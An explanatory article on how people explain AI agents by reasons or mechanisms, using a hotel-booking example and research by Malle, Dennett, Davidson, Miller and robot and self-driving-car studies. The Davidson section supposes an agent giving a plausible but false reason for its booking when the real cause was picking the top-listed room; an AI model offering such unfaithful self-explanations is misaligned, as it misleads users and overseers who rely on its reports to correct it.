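# Reasons versus mechanisms in how people want AI agents explained

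## What is the difference between explaining an action by reasons and by mechanisms?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, such as searching the web, filling in forms, spending money, or writing and running code. When a user asks why an agent did something unexpected, the answer can take two broad forms. A reason explanation cites the beliefs, desires or valuings in light of which the agent chose its action. A mechanistic explanation cites the prior events, parts or processes that produced the action, without appealing to a purpose. Philosophers and psychologists worked out this distinction with humans in mind, and AI researchers have since borrowed much of their vocabulary.

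Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for the second week of May and adds "provisional dates". The agent finds a non-refundable room at 140 euros a night and a comparable one at 170 euros with free cancellation. It books the more expensive room, and the user, who expected the cheaper one, wants to know why. All the answers in the table below could be true at once.

| Kind of explanation | What it cites | The hotel booking |
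| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason: belief | Something the agent took to be true | It thought the trip might move. |
| Reason: desire | Something the agent wanted to bring about | It wanted the user to be able to cancel without losing money. |
| Reason: valuing | A liking or preference of the agent | It prefers flexible bookings to cheap ones. |
| Causal history | What lies behind the agent's reasons, such as character, upbringing or training | Its training rewarded caution with other people's money. |
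| Enabling factor | Whatever let an intended action succeed, such as a skill, a tool or a permission | It had access to the user's payment card. |
| Feature-based | The inputs that weighed most in the output | The words "provisional dates" weighed most in the choice. |
| Counterfactual | How the outcome would have differed had something else been different | With firm dates in the request, it would have booked the cheaper room. |
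| Contrastive | Whatever answers "why this rather than that?" | It took the 170-euro room over the 140-euro one because only the dearer room allowed a change of dates. |

AI researchers call an answer like the one in the desire row a goal-based explanation, because it cites the goal the action served. Goal-based explanations are a kind of teleological explanation, a wider class that includes any explanation by purpose or function and so covers hearts and can-openers as well as agents. The feature-based answer is mechanistic. So is the remark about training, taken by itself, but anyone who offers it as a causal history assumes that the agent had reasons and that the training led to them. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are defined by their form, and either can cite reasons or mechanisms. A counterfactual can be about a reason, as in "Had the agent believed the dates were firm,"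 or about a mechanism, as in "had the word 'provisional' been missing from the input."

### How people sort explanations

People draw most of these distinctions without being taught, and the psychologist Bertram Malle developed a theory of how they do it. *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) presents the theory as a short series of questions for coders classifying people's explanations of one another's behavior.

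The coder first asks whether the explainer regards the behaviour as intentional. If not, the explanation is a cause explanation, as when Anne yawned through the lecture because she had not slept enough. Mentioning a belief or desire does not by itself make something a reason explanation. Malle, Knobe and Nelson illustrate this in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* with two explanations that cite the same desire: Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, and Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. She acted on the desire when she studied, but it made her nervous without her choosing to be.

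Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, reports that people's concept of intentional behaviour has five components: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the behaviour leads to it, an intention to perform the behaviour, the skill to perform it, and awareness of performing it. Participants asked to define "intentional" left out skill. It emerged only when participants judged specific cases, and would not say that a man had intentionally landed a penny on heads without evidence that he had learned how. In another experiment, one group of students rated how intentional twenty behaviours were, and the ratings strongly predicted whether a second group would explain those behaviours with reasons or causes (r = 0.93). Malle also tested the reverse by taking two ambiguous behaviours, such as Anne's driving above the speed limit, and supplying either a reason or a cause. People judged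 the behaviour intentional when they read a reason and unintentional when they read a cause.

Twenty behaviours and some student samples provide limited evidence, and the correlation cannot show that people decide whether an action was intentional before they look for an explanation. The reversed experiment suggests that judgments of intention and explanations influence each other. If the same holds for machines, which is a separate empirical question, then explaining the hotel booking by the agent's reasons also encourages the listener to see it as deliberate.

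Once the behaviour counts as intentional, Malle's coder asks whether the explanation is about the intention or only about the action's success. In "Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee", the coffee explains how she managed to finish, not why she was trying to, so it is an enabling factor. The payment card is also an enabling factor, because it made the booking possible but doesn't explain the extra thirty euros to a user wondering about them.

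The remaining explanations divide according to whether the agent had the cited thing in mind when forming the intention. Knobe and Malle's *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* gives the example of Jessie, who has punished her son. One person explains that she thought he had broken the window, and another that she is a tyrant. Jessie might well have reasoned that her son broke the window and that she should therefore punish him, but she would hardly have reasoned that she is a tyrant and should therefore punish him. Both explanations may be true, and her tyranny may be the more important fact about the household, but only the first explanation gives her reason. Her character is part of the causal history, since it helps explain why she saw a broken window as grounds for punishment. The AI agent's cautious training plays roughly the same role in the hotel booking as Jessie's character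 does in the punishment.

Malle and colleagues trace the difference to two assumptions that people make when they give a reason and drop when they give a causal history. One is subjectivity: the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room" collapses if the speaker adds that Anne had no idea he had helped. The other is rationality, meaning that the reason and the action must fit together as a piece of practical reasoning:

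- X wanted outcome O.
- X believed that action A leads to O.
- Therefore X intended to do A.

The agent booked a refundable room because it wanted the user to be free to change dates and believed that a refundable room would make that possible. From these reasons it could infer "I should book the refundable room", but it could not infer this from "my training rewarded caution", which describes a mechanism.

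Of Malle's three types of reason, beliefs can be true or false and desires can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, but neither distinction applies to valuings. People often leave out the mental verb, which makes explanations of AI harder to classify. "She is taking an umbrella because it's going to rain" gives a belief reason, just as "because she thinks it's going to rain" does, but Knobe and Malle point out that a speaker who omits "she thinks" also endorses the belief. "The agent chose the refundable room because the dates were provisional" may likewise be a belief reason with the verb left out, or it may be a loose report that certain words in the input had the most influence on the choice. The second claim could be true and the first false if, say, the word "provisional" pushes the agent towards refundable rooms even in a sentence stating that the dates are no longer provisional.

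Explanations also depend on who is explaining. Knobe and Malle report that, across six studies with more than 600 participants and over 5,000 explanations, people explaining their own behaviour gave about one and a half times as many reasons as people explaining someone else's, while observers gave about twice as many causal histories. This is probably because people know their own reasons, or believe they do, while observers who cannot work out the reasons fall back on character and background. The user of an AI agent is always an observer. When the agent explains itself, it speaks as the one who acted, and listeners assume that whoever acted knows the reasons. It is far from obvious that this assumption is justified for an AI agent.

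*How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) offers an alternative to Malle's model, with seven categories that include goals, dispositions, temporary states and events. Rules link the categories: people explain actions by goals, and goals by higher goals or by temporary states. In experiments, people gave explanations that followed these rules more often and more quickly than explanations that did not. Like Malle's, this model explains actions directly by goals and only indirectly by dispositions, but it lacks his test of what the agent had in mind. That test is useful for explaining AI agents because it separates what an agent took into account from what made it the kind of agent it is.

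### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies, or stances, that a person can use to predict the same object's behaviour. From the physical stance, the person works out what the object is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the person ignores the material and assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. But the design stance covers only designed behaviour, so someone who wants to know what the clock will do when full of liquid helium must go back to physics.

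Taking the intentional stance means treating the object as a rational agent. The predictor works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and finally what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. On this stance, Dennett's chess computer will not take the knight because it knows of a line of play that would lose it a rook, and it does not want that to happen. The same method works for the hotel agent. Nobody could predict its booking from the electrical state of the chips. A developer who knew its training in detail might be able to predict it from the design stance. A user who knew only that the agent had read the words "provisional dates" and was meant to serve the user's interests could guess in a few seconds that it would book a refundable room.

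Dennett applies the strategy to thermostats, clams and apple trees, and recalls an electrician who explained that lightning wants to find the best path to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. If even lightning can be described as wanting something, then describing an AI agent that way shows very little about the agent. Dennett has a stricter standard for true believers, whose behaviour must be "reliably and voluminously" predictable using the strategy. He thinks a system that meets this standard has beliefs in the fullest sense, whether or not anyone can find those beliefs inside it.

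Unexpected behaviour poses a further difficulty for the intentional stance, which starts from what the agent ought to believe and want and so works best when the agent behaves sensibly. The stance can accommodate errors, but Dennett notes that a false belief needs a special story about where it came from. If an agent books the wrong week because it read an out-of-date email, the email provides that story. There is probably no such story for an agent that books the same room forty times in a row, so the observer has to look at the machinery, as with the clock in helium.

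Dennett also distinguishes two meanings of "why", as the computer scientist Tim Miller reports in a survey. It can mean "how come?", which calls for a process, or "what for?", which calls for a purpose. Planets are spherical because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are spherical because their designers wanted them to roll. A ball bearing has a purpose but no reasons of its own, so teleological explanation applies to more things than reason explanation does. A user who asks what the cancellation option is for may want to know the agent's purpose or the purpose of the people who built it.

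### Reasons as causes

For a time many philosophers denied that reasons cause anything. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes it, a causal explanation brings an event under a law, as when the behaviour of gases explains why a kettle whistles, while a reason shows how an action fits into a pattern of rational conduct. Reasons and mechanisms are then not rivals, and the agent's reasons can explain the booking even if the weights of a neural network caused it.

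*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints the 1963 paper that broke this consensus. Davidson argues that the cause of an action is its "primary reason", which is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind together with a belief that this action is of that kind. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise will help, and exercise, but do so for some other reason, perhaps to please his doctor. Davidson argues that the man exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, rather than merely exercising *and* wanting to lose weight, when the wanting causes the exercising. He challenges opponents to find another explanation of the difference.

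Davidson replies to the objection that no laws connect reasons with actions by arguing that people often know what caused an event without knowing the relevant law. Anyone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke. Laws may also describe events in different terms than we do. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports a catastrophe it caused on page 13. It would be silly to look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13, even though some law covers the hurricane and the catastrophe under other descriptions. For human actions, Davidson allows that those descriptions may be neurological, chemical or physical.

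By this argument, "it wanted to keep the dates open" and "these inputs, passing through these weights, produced this booking" can both describe the same cause of the hotel agent's booking, much as "the hurricane" and "the event on page 5" refer to one storm. A person may want one description or the other for a given purpose, but need not choose between them as competing causes.

A reason may explain an action under one description but not another. In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Likewise, the agent may have broken the user's travel budget by booking the refundable room. Its goal of keeping the dates open explains why it chose a refundable room. If it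 took no account of the budget, however, it had no reason for overspending, and a user who asks "why did you overspend?" and is given a reason gets an answer to a different question.

On this argument, a plausible reason can still be false. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and who may be mistaken about which motive led him to do it. Suppose the hotel website lists refundable rooms first and the agent tends to take whatever is at the top. "It wanted to protect you from a change of dates" would still make sense of the booking, but it would be false. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the behaviour. If reasons are causes, reason explanations can be more or less faithful, just as mechanistic ones can, and evidence about the mechanism can count against them.

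Davidson's view prevailed, and many now consider it obviously true, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a handbook chapter on the episode. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious and widespread complaint is that his wider theory of mind gives mental states no causal role, since only physical descriptions figure in strict laws. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, raises a different objection. Psychologists who study everyday explanation tend to cite Davidson for the assumption that people think of beliefs as inner causes, but Curry argues that there is no good evidence that people do. On this reading, the experiments, including Malle's, fit equally well with Gilbert Ryle's older idea that to ascribe a belief is to place behaviour in a wider pattern of living. The dispute affects what would refute a reason explanation, since a follower of Davidson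 would look for what caused the booking, while a follower of Ryle would look at what else the agent does. In the website case, both would want to reverse the order of the rooms and see what the agent books, so the practical difference may be smaller than the philosophical one.

### From features to goals in explainable AI

Explainable AI research tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the first wave of this work to the expert systems of about three decades earlier, which applied rules supplied by human specialists. Interest revived because many AI applications had few users, partly because people didn't trust them, and researchers hoped that people would trust systems they could understand. Much of the revived work dealt with classifiers, systems that take one input and return one label. A classifier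 that labels a photograph a spider has no goal in the ordinary sense, so it is natural to explain the label by showing which parts of the photograph counted, for example with a heat map over the image. Feature-based explanation of single predictions developed around such systems.

Agents that act over many steps lend themselves to a different kind of explanation, and a smaller line of work explained them by their goals. This work could draw on the belief-desire-intention architecture, a software design that already stored an agent's beliefs, goals and current plans explicitly. A program can read these out and present them as reasons.

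Miller objected that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reported four findings. People want contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes, which the explainer selects from many with some bias. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the explainer considers what the listener already believes.

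The finding about contrast matters most in practice. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. In his example, a user asks why a program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and "because it has eight legs" is a good answer, since beetles have six. The same answer fails if the user asks why the label wasn't octopus, since an octopus also has eight, so the program has to reply that it classifies only arthropods. In the hotel example, the user's foil was the cheaper room. If it had been "wait until I confirm the dates", mentioning free cancellation would have missed the point, and the word "provisional" would have looked like a reason to wait.

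Miller recommends Malle's theory as the most mature foundation for explaining agents that act on goals, but one of his applications of it is doubtful. He describes a planning program that picks action *a* over action *b* because *a* costs less, and he classes this explanation as a causal history because minimising cost is something like the program's personality. By Malle's own test, this seems half right. The program's tendency to minimise cost is causal history, like Jessie's tyranny. But the program computed and compared the costs of *a* and *b* while choosing, so the fact that *a* costs less looks much more like a belief reason. Malle's categories were made for people and need some care when applied to programs. Miller's survey reviews research on how people explain things to one another, so it could not test how users of AI systems respond.

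### What an explanation is for

An overseer is anyone who must judge, correct or answer for an agent's behaviour, such as a user, developer, auditor or regulator. Overseers want an explanation to please them, help them predict the agent, help them correct it, and help them decide who is responsible, but an explanation that does one of these may not do the others. Doing any of these is also different from being true, since a false explanation can please overseers and a true one may be useless to someone who cannot act on it.

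Liking is the easiest to measure, since researchers can just ask people to rate what they have read. Theory offers arguments both for and against using reasons to predict actions. Dennett holds that the intentional strategy works on people almost all the time. Davidson thinks that a single reason is a poor guide to what someone will do next, because the reason that stands out afterwards was only one of many considerations at the time. If people know only that the hotel agent wanted to keep the dates open, they can't tell whether the agent, which chose flexibility at thirty euros a night, would still choose it at ninety. A counterfactual that gave the price at which the choice changes would be more useful here, but it wouldn't help them predict how the agent would book a flight, whereas the reason might.

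How an overseer can correct an agent depends on what the overseer can change. Malle observes that people usually change one another's intentional behaviour by changing the reasons for it, through commands, persuasion or negotiation. The hotel user can similarly tell the agent that the dates are now firm, or that price comes first. If the agent chose on those grounds, the new instruction will correct its choice. If it was taking the top result on the page, the instruction may do nothing, and someone who can change the agent's training or the software around it will have to fix the problem. A blunter remedy is to remove an enabling factor by taking away the payment card.

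An explanation that assigns responsibility is also partly a judgement. In Malle's account, people assign credit and blame based on both what the agent had in mind and how skilfully it acted. Even the word "cause", which seems neutral, can imply blame. In an experiment that Miller describes, only administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from a cupboard, but a professor and an assistant each take one, leaving none. Participants rated the professor's contribution to the shortage more than three times as high as the assistant's. Similarly, an overseer who asks what caused an agent to overspend may be asking who should not have allowed it.

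## Do people explain machines the way they explain people?

Malle built his categories from explanations of human behaviour. Several research groups have since tested whether people use the same categories for robots and self-driving cars, and for the most part they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of why people describe AI in human terms, recounts a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric shapes. Viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. A robot mopping a floor gives an observer far more to interpret than a moving triangle does, so it is not very surprising that people extend the categories to machines. It is less clear where people explain machines differently, and whether they mean it literally when they say that a machine wants something.

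### Rating ready-made explanations

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, gave 90 university students in Sweden eight captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. The pictures showed Ellis as a person to 47 students and as a humanoid robot to the other 43. Half the captions described something good, such as "Ellis mops the floor", and half something bad, such as "Ellis burns the cake". Students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on seven-point scales. They then rated the plausibility of seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, a temporary state and a personality trait. These causes came from the model described earlier as an alternative to Malle's.

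The students judged the robot and the person similarly. Average ratings of intentionality were almost identical, at 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. They thought the person had somewhat more control (4.61 against 4.08), especially over lying about the dinner and being happy in the kitchen. Their ratings of causes differed significantly between the person and the robot in 12 of 58 comparisons, nine of which concerned goals or personality.

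Students rated a conscious goal as a better explanation for the person's fantastic cake (6.4 out of 7) than for the robot's (5.8). They found a goal implausible for both burnt cakes, but more so for the person's (1.4) than for the robot's (2.3), and the ratings for the broken glass were similar. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoids as more malevolent than humans. Ratings of about 2 out of 7 are weak evidence for that, and the students may just have thought that robots have fewer accidents. Thellman and colleagues also report in their results that students rated three of the four bad behaviours as less intentional in the robot, but in their discussion they say more intentional, which fits the goal ratings better.

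In five of the eight cases, students were also less willing to explain the robot's behaviour by its personality. This may be partly because the Swedish term for "disposition" can also mean "personality trait", and people may be reluctant to attribute a personality to a robot. In a different experiment, reported in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, participants did attribute a robot's behaviour to its disposition, even when the robot had been forced into it, a mistake people also make about one another.

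The students could only rate the causes on the list, which came from a theory of human behaviour and did not include "it was programmed to". Someone who thought programming was the real answer still had to rate how plausible a conscious goal was. The study therefore shows that people find human-style explanations about as plausible for a robot as for a person when given them, but it can't show that people would come up with them unprompted.

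### Explanations in people's own words

De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's explanations of robot behavior subtly reveal mental state inferences*, avoided this problem by collecting free explanations and coding them with Malle's scheme, so they never had to ask people whether a robot has beliefs. Thellman and de Graaf point out in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that people's choice of explanation, including whether they use a mental verb such as "thought", shows what they assume.

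According to Thellman and de Graaf, this work and the kitchen study suggest that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans. De Graaf and Malle also proposed a category for answers that cite a robot's programming, which is rarely needed for explanations of human behavior. These answers have no obvious single place in Malle's scheme, because "It was programmed to check the door" can be the causal history of a robot's reasons or a way of denying that the robot had any.

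*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) shows how often people use the programming category and what they say instead. Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in the UK one of three household robots. The least human-looking was a Toyota machine with a gripper, which scores about 10 out of 100 in a database of robots' human-likeness. Nao, a small humanoid, scores 46, and Nadine, a lifelike android, scores 97. Participants read descriptions of ten chores the robot had done and, for each, wrote the explanation they would expect from it. Kopecka and Such then sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a mental capacity.

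Most of the answers referred to what the robot knew, wanted or perceived, even for the Toyota robot with its gripper (64%, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine). Only four explanations mentioned a feeling, such as a robot being fed up with being indoors. This fits other research, which Kopecka and Such cite, in which people credit robots with some ability to think and act but much less ability to feel. Only two explanations presented the action as a choice between alternatives, so the wording gave little sign of Miller's point that people want to know "why this rather than that?", although a contrast can be implied without being stated.

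Some machine-like explanations depended on the robot's looks. Participants more often wrote that the Toyota robot had scanned something or that its sensors had been triggered. Kopecka and Such suspect that people use this language to resist treating the robot as a mind while recognising that it responds to its surroundings. The more human a robot looked, the less often participants mentioned the user's instructions, perhaps because they saw the robot less as a tool. They mentioned programming about equally often for all three robots.

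These percentages depend partly on how Kopecka and Such coded the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as an explanation that implies perception, because the robot would have had to notice the empty fridge. That is reasonable, but the sentence is as ambiguous as "because the dates were provisional" in the hotel example. A stricter coder who required a word such as "saw" or "wanted" would have found a lower figure. The researchers also introduced every robot as autonomous and asked "Why did the robot do it?", which invites people to give a purpose. They included no human for comparison, so nobody can tell from these data whether 64% is low. The correlation with appearance was weak (0.18), and they did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

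### Explaining a self-driving car

Robots with faces and arms might be a special case. A car looks nothing like a person, though people are used to seeing a person inside one. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with a blue car whose behaviour might need explaining. In one, the car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck. In another, it keeps waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the road.

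In the first of two studies, 54 people in the United States wrote explanations. Each watched seven of the scenes, learned where the blue car was heading, and answered four prompts about each scene. Half read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". The table gives the paraphrased prompts, with answers about a scene in which the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. The numbers are average quality ratings out of five.

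| Prompt | What the writer had to do | A highly rated answer | A poorly rated answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | Describe what the car did | Not rated | Not rated |
| Teleological | Explain why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal | It acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | "It just followed the directions" (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | Explain how the scene influenced the car's actions | Two pedestrians were waiting to cross, and the sharp turn required it to slow down (4.78) | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" (2) |
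| Counterfactual | Describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking" (2.13) |

In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations given in answer to the last three prompts. Each rater had a short lesson in the terms, then watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it. Five to seven people rated each explanation. They rated how far the explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, and Gyevnar and colleagues averaged these three ratings into a single quality score. They published the explanations and ratings as a dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

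Perceived reference to the car's goals was the best predictor of quality: the more a rater thought an explanation dealt with what the car was trying to do, the better they thought it was. References to other road users and to the road also predicted quality, but less strongly. The pattern held for all three prompts, so even among counterfactual and mechanistic answers, people preferred those that referred to the car's goals.

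This is a correlation between two ratings that the same person made of the same sentence. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything, including how well it deals with the car's goals. The prompts provide a better test because the researchers controlled them, and answers to the mechanistic prompt scored as well as answers to the teleological one. Both scored slightly higher than counterfactual answers (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09). As the table shows, ratings of answers to the same prompt could differ by more than two and a half points, so how well someone wrote mattered far more than which prompt they answered.

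The teleological prompt produced more talk of goals, but its answers didn't score higher. One likely reason is that they mentioned other road users less often, and raters liked hearing about those too. Another is that the mechanistic prompt asked what in the scene had influenced the car, not about its cameras, software or training. "It stopped because pedestrians were waiting to cross" is a good answer to that prompt, but by Malle's test it could easily be a belief reason with a verb such as "believed" left out. The experiment therefore came closer to comparing goals with circumstances than reasons with mechanisms. It provides little evidence about how people would react to an account of the car's internal workings, and Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew more about the AI driving the car might prefer something else.

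The counterfactual prompt had a different problem. It asked writers to describe changes to the scene, but raters judged their answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the lower scores, since counterfactual answers were the longest on average and raters generally preferred longer explanations. In an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones, but the system was much simpler and only judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people stop favouring simple counterfactuals once a system is complex enough to seem like an agent. That is possible, but the two experiments also asked people for different things.

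People often mixed the different kinds of explanation. Raters judged that 73% of the 986 explanations contained at least two kinds. Even when the prompt asked only what the car did, 138 of 361 descriptions (38%) contained a phrase from a list of purposive expressions. But the list was loose enough to include "need to" and "have to", which often express no purpose. By far the most common phrase was "wait to", which does sound purposeful, but English has few other ways to describe a car standing at a crossing.

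Gyevnar and colleagues also found that explanations received similar ratings for quality and for reference to goals whether the writer had been explaining a "car" or a "self-driving car". The statistics favoured no difference over a difference by about fifty to one. The researchers conclude that people have no qualms about giving autonomous vehicles beliefs and desires, but the study shows only that writers who had a self-driving car in mind produced explanations much like the other writers'. It can't show that people accept talk of goals equally for human drivers and self-driving cars, because the label changed only for the 54 writers. The questions put to the raters always referred to a self-driving car, so raters never judged an explanation of what they had been told was a human driver. The writers had also just learned the car's destination, which gave them a goal to mention.

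The effect on trust was weaker still. Raters scored how much each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, and mechanistic and teleological answers scored barely higher than counterfactual ones. For teleological answers, the difference could have been zero. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the car better, and they list this as an open question. A rater could have given an explanation the top score and still been unable to say what the car would do at the next crossing. Driving is also unusually familiar. Most participants held a licence and could draw on their own reasons for braking or waiting, which would not help them explain how software routes traffic through a computer network.

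### Do people mean it literally?

People say that a laptop "won't talk to the printer" without believing that either machine has a mind. The same could be true when they say that a car "wants to let the pedestrians cross". Thellman and colleagues give the example of Donald Duck. Anyone watching him chase Chip and Dale understands that he is angry and wants his pancakes back, without having to believe that he exists. The students in their experiment might also have judged the robot's goals without believing that it had any, and the questionnaire could not have shown whether they did.

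Datteri (2025) notes that a large and growing literature covers how people attribute mental states to robots, but that few experiments test whether people believe those states exist. Dennett's influence may be part of the reason, since some researchers read him as treating such beliefs as no more than useful for prediction. The article's preprint, *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), sets out several positions that an ordinary person might take. Suppose five users, each holding a different position, say that the hotel agent wanted to keep the dates open. The realist means that the agent had that desire. The fictionalist is speaking as people speak about Donald Duck, while the reductionist uses "wanted" as shorthand for some state of the software. The instrumentalist uses the word only because it helps with prediction, and the agnostic has no view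 on whether the desire exists.

What someone says, or doesn't say, is therefore weak evidence of what they believe. The preprint points out that a belief about a robot's mind can lead to different behaviour in different circumstances, and that someone who holds such a belief may stand still and say nothing.

People tend to be more cautious about attributing minds to machines when asked directly than when explaining a machine's behavior in their own words. Kopecka and Such compare their results with an earlier study in which people attributed mental capacities only to robots above a certain level of human-likeness. In their own study, participants gave mental explanations for the robot with the gripper most of the time. They suggest that people attribute minds to robots automatically, then hold back when they have time to think. But the same gap would appear if people's explanations were figurative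 and their answers to direct questions were literal. The two studies also differed in more than the form of the question, since Kopecka and Such had described an autonomous robot doing chores.

Brain research has not settled the question. Thellman and colleagues cite experiments in which watching a robot perform goal-directed actions, such as grasping a glass by the stem, produced brain activity similar to that produced by watching a human. They also cite a study that did not find the brain activity associated with the intentional stance in people playing rock-paper-scissors against an artificial opponent. That result may not apply to more complex situations, because a simple game gives players little reason to think about an opponent's beliefs.

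A more promising approach is to see whether people act on what they say. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 people watched a man try to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to under another while it was looking away. 19% of participants explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the man was deceiving it, although Thellman and de Graaf think robots of this kind are not built to have beliefs about other minds. The participants who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, which would be odd if the explanation had been only a manner of speaking. But the experimenters did not control who gave this explanation, and suspicious people may be quicker both to see through a trick and to turn down a bad offer.

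Whether an overseer takes an explanation literally or figuratively probably matters most when it changes what they infer about the agent. Someone who treats "it wanted to keep the dates open" as shorthand for one booking expects nothing further from the agent. Someone who takes it literally might expect the agent to notice when the dates become firm, to warn about deadlines and perhaps to care if the trip falls through. The first two expectations might be sensible for a capable agent, but nothing in the booking supports the third. In an experiment, asking people which of these they expect after reading the explanation would reveal more than asking whether the agent has a mind.

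### From robots to chatbots

All the experiments above used robots or cars, while the hotel agent has no body. They also mostly used pictures, short videos or written descriptions, so participants were explaining machines they had never dealt with themselves. Applying the results to language-model agents therefore requires extrapolation, but there are reasons to think that people's explanations of those agents would more closely resemble their explanations of humans.

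The main reason is language. People normally encounter fluent, relevant sentences only from other people, and they take such sentences as expressions of belief and intention. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the resulting tendency to perceive a mind in text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They argue that people may do this even when they know a computer wrote the text. Ordinary grammar adds to the effect, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

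Researchers still call the tendency to read too much understanding into a program the ELIZA effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that people reacted to in this way. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that modern language models are different. The impression of dealing with a real speaker soon wears off with ELIZA, but it can last through a long conversation with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a more lasting impression is not necessarily more accurate, and that better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. They separate "as-if" descriptions, which mention goals or memory because those words fit what a system does, from the stronger claim that it has intentions or understanding. People's willingness to talk as if language models have such states is poor evidence of whether they do.

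Agents also differ from the machines in these experiments in that they can explain themselves. The blue car was silent, so people had to work out its reasons from what it did. A user who asks the hotel agent why it chose the more expensive room will get a first-person answer that probably includes a goal and a belief. Because that answer is already framed in the intentional stance, the user no longer has to decide whether to adopt it. Results on how people explain a silent machine may therefore be of little use in predicting how they judge a machine's account of itself.

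Culture may matter too. The participants in the kitchen, household and driving studies came from Sweden, the UK and the United States. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues on animism, the belief that objects or natural phenomena can have a life or spirit. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs tended to credit robots with more thought but not more emotion, while the pattern was reversed among Western participants. People in some places might therefore be more interested than others in hearing about a machine's goals, even if people everywhere sometimes talk about machines as if they had minds.

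Kopecka and Such caution that their results concern the explanations people expect from a robot, which may not be the ones people would prefer or find most useful. For example, someone may expect a cleaning robot to say that the floor was dirty but prefer to hear why it started at six in the morning.

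## How does an agent produce reasons, and which ones do people prefer?

To study which reasons people prefer, researchers need an agent that can give reasons. Most have used belief-desire-intention agents, which can report the goals and beliefs stored in their programs. Agents built around language models usually have no stored list of goals, so the method doesn't apply to them directly. The older agents are still useful for research because the experimenter knows which reasons the program used and can choose which ones to show people.

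### Reading reasons off a program

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use the example of a household robot whose owner has asked for a beer. Each plan in the robot's program has a trigger (the event that makes the plan relevant), a context (the beliefs that must hold), and a body (the steps to take). One plan applies when the robot is at the fridge and there is beer inside, and its steps include opening the fridge and taking one. Another applies when the fridge has no beer, and its only step is to order more. The robot repeatedly picks an event, finds the plans with that trigger, discards those whose context conflicts with its beliefs, and commits to one of the rest. If it orders beer, the program already contains the reason, which is that the owner wanted a beer and the robot believed there was none in the fridge.

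*Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, describes Debrief, an earlier system for explaining the behaviour of simulated characters in training exercises. Debrief inferred what a character must have believed without access to its actual beliefs. Such inference is unnecessary when the same beliefs and goals both produce and explain the behaviour.

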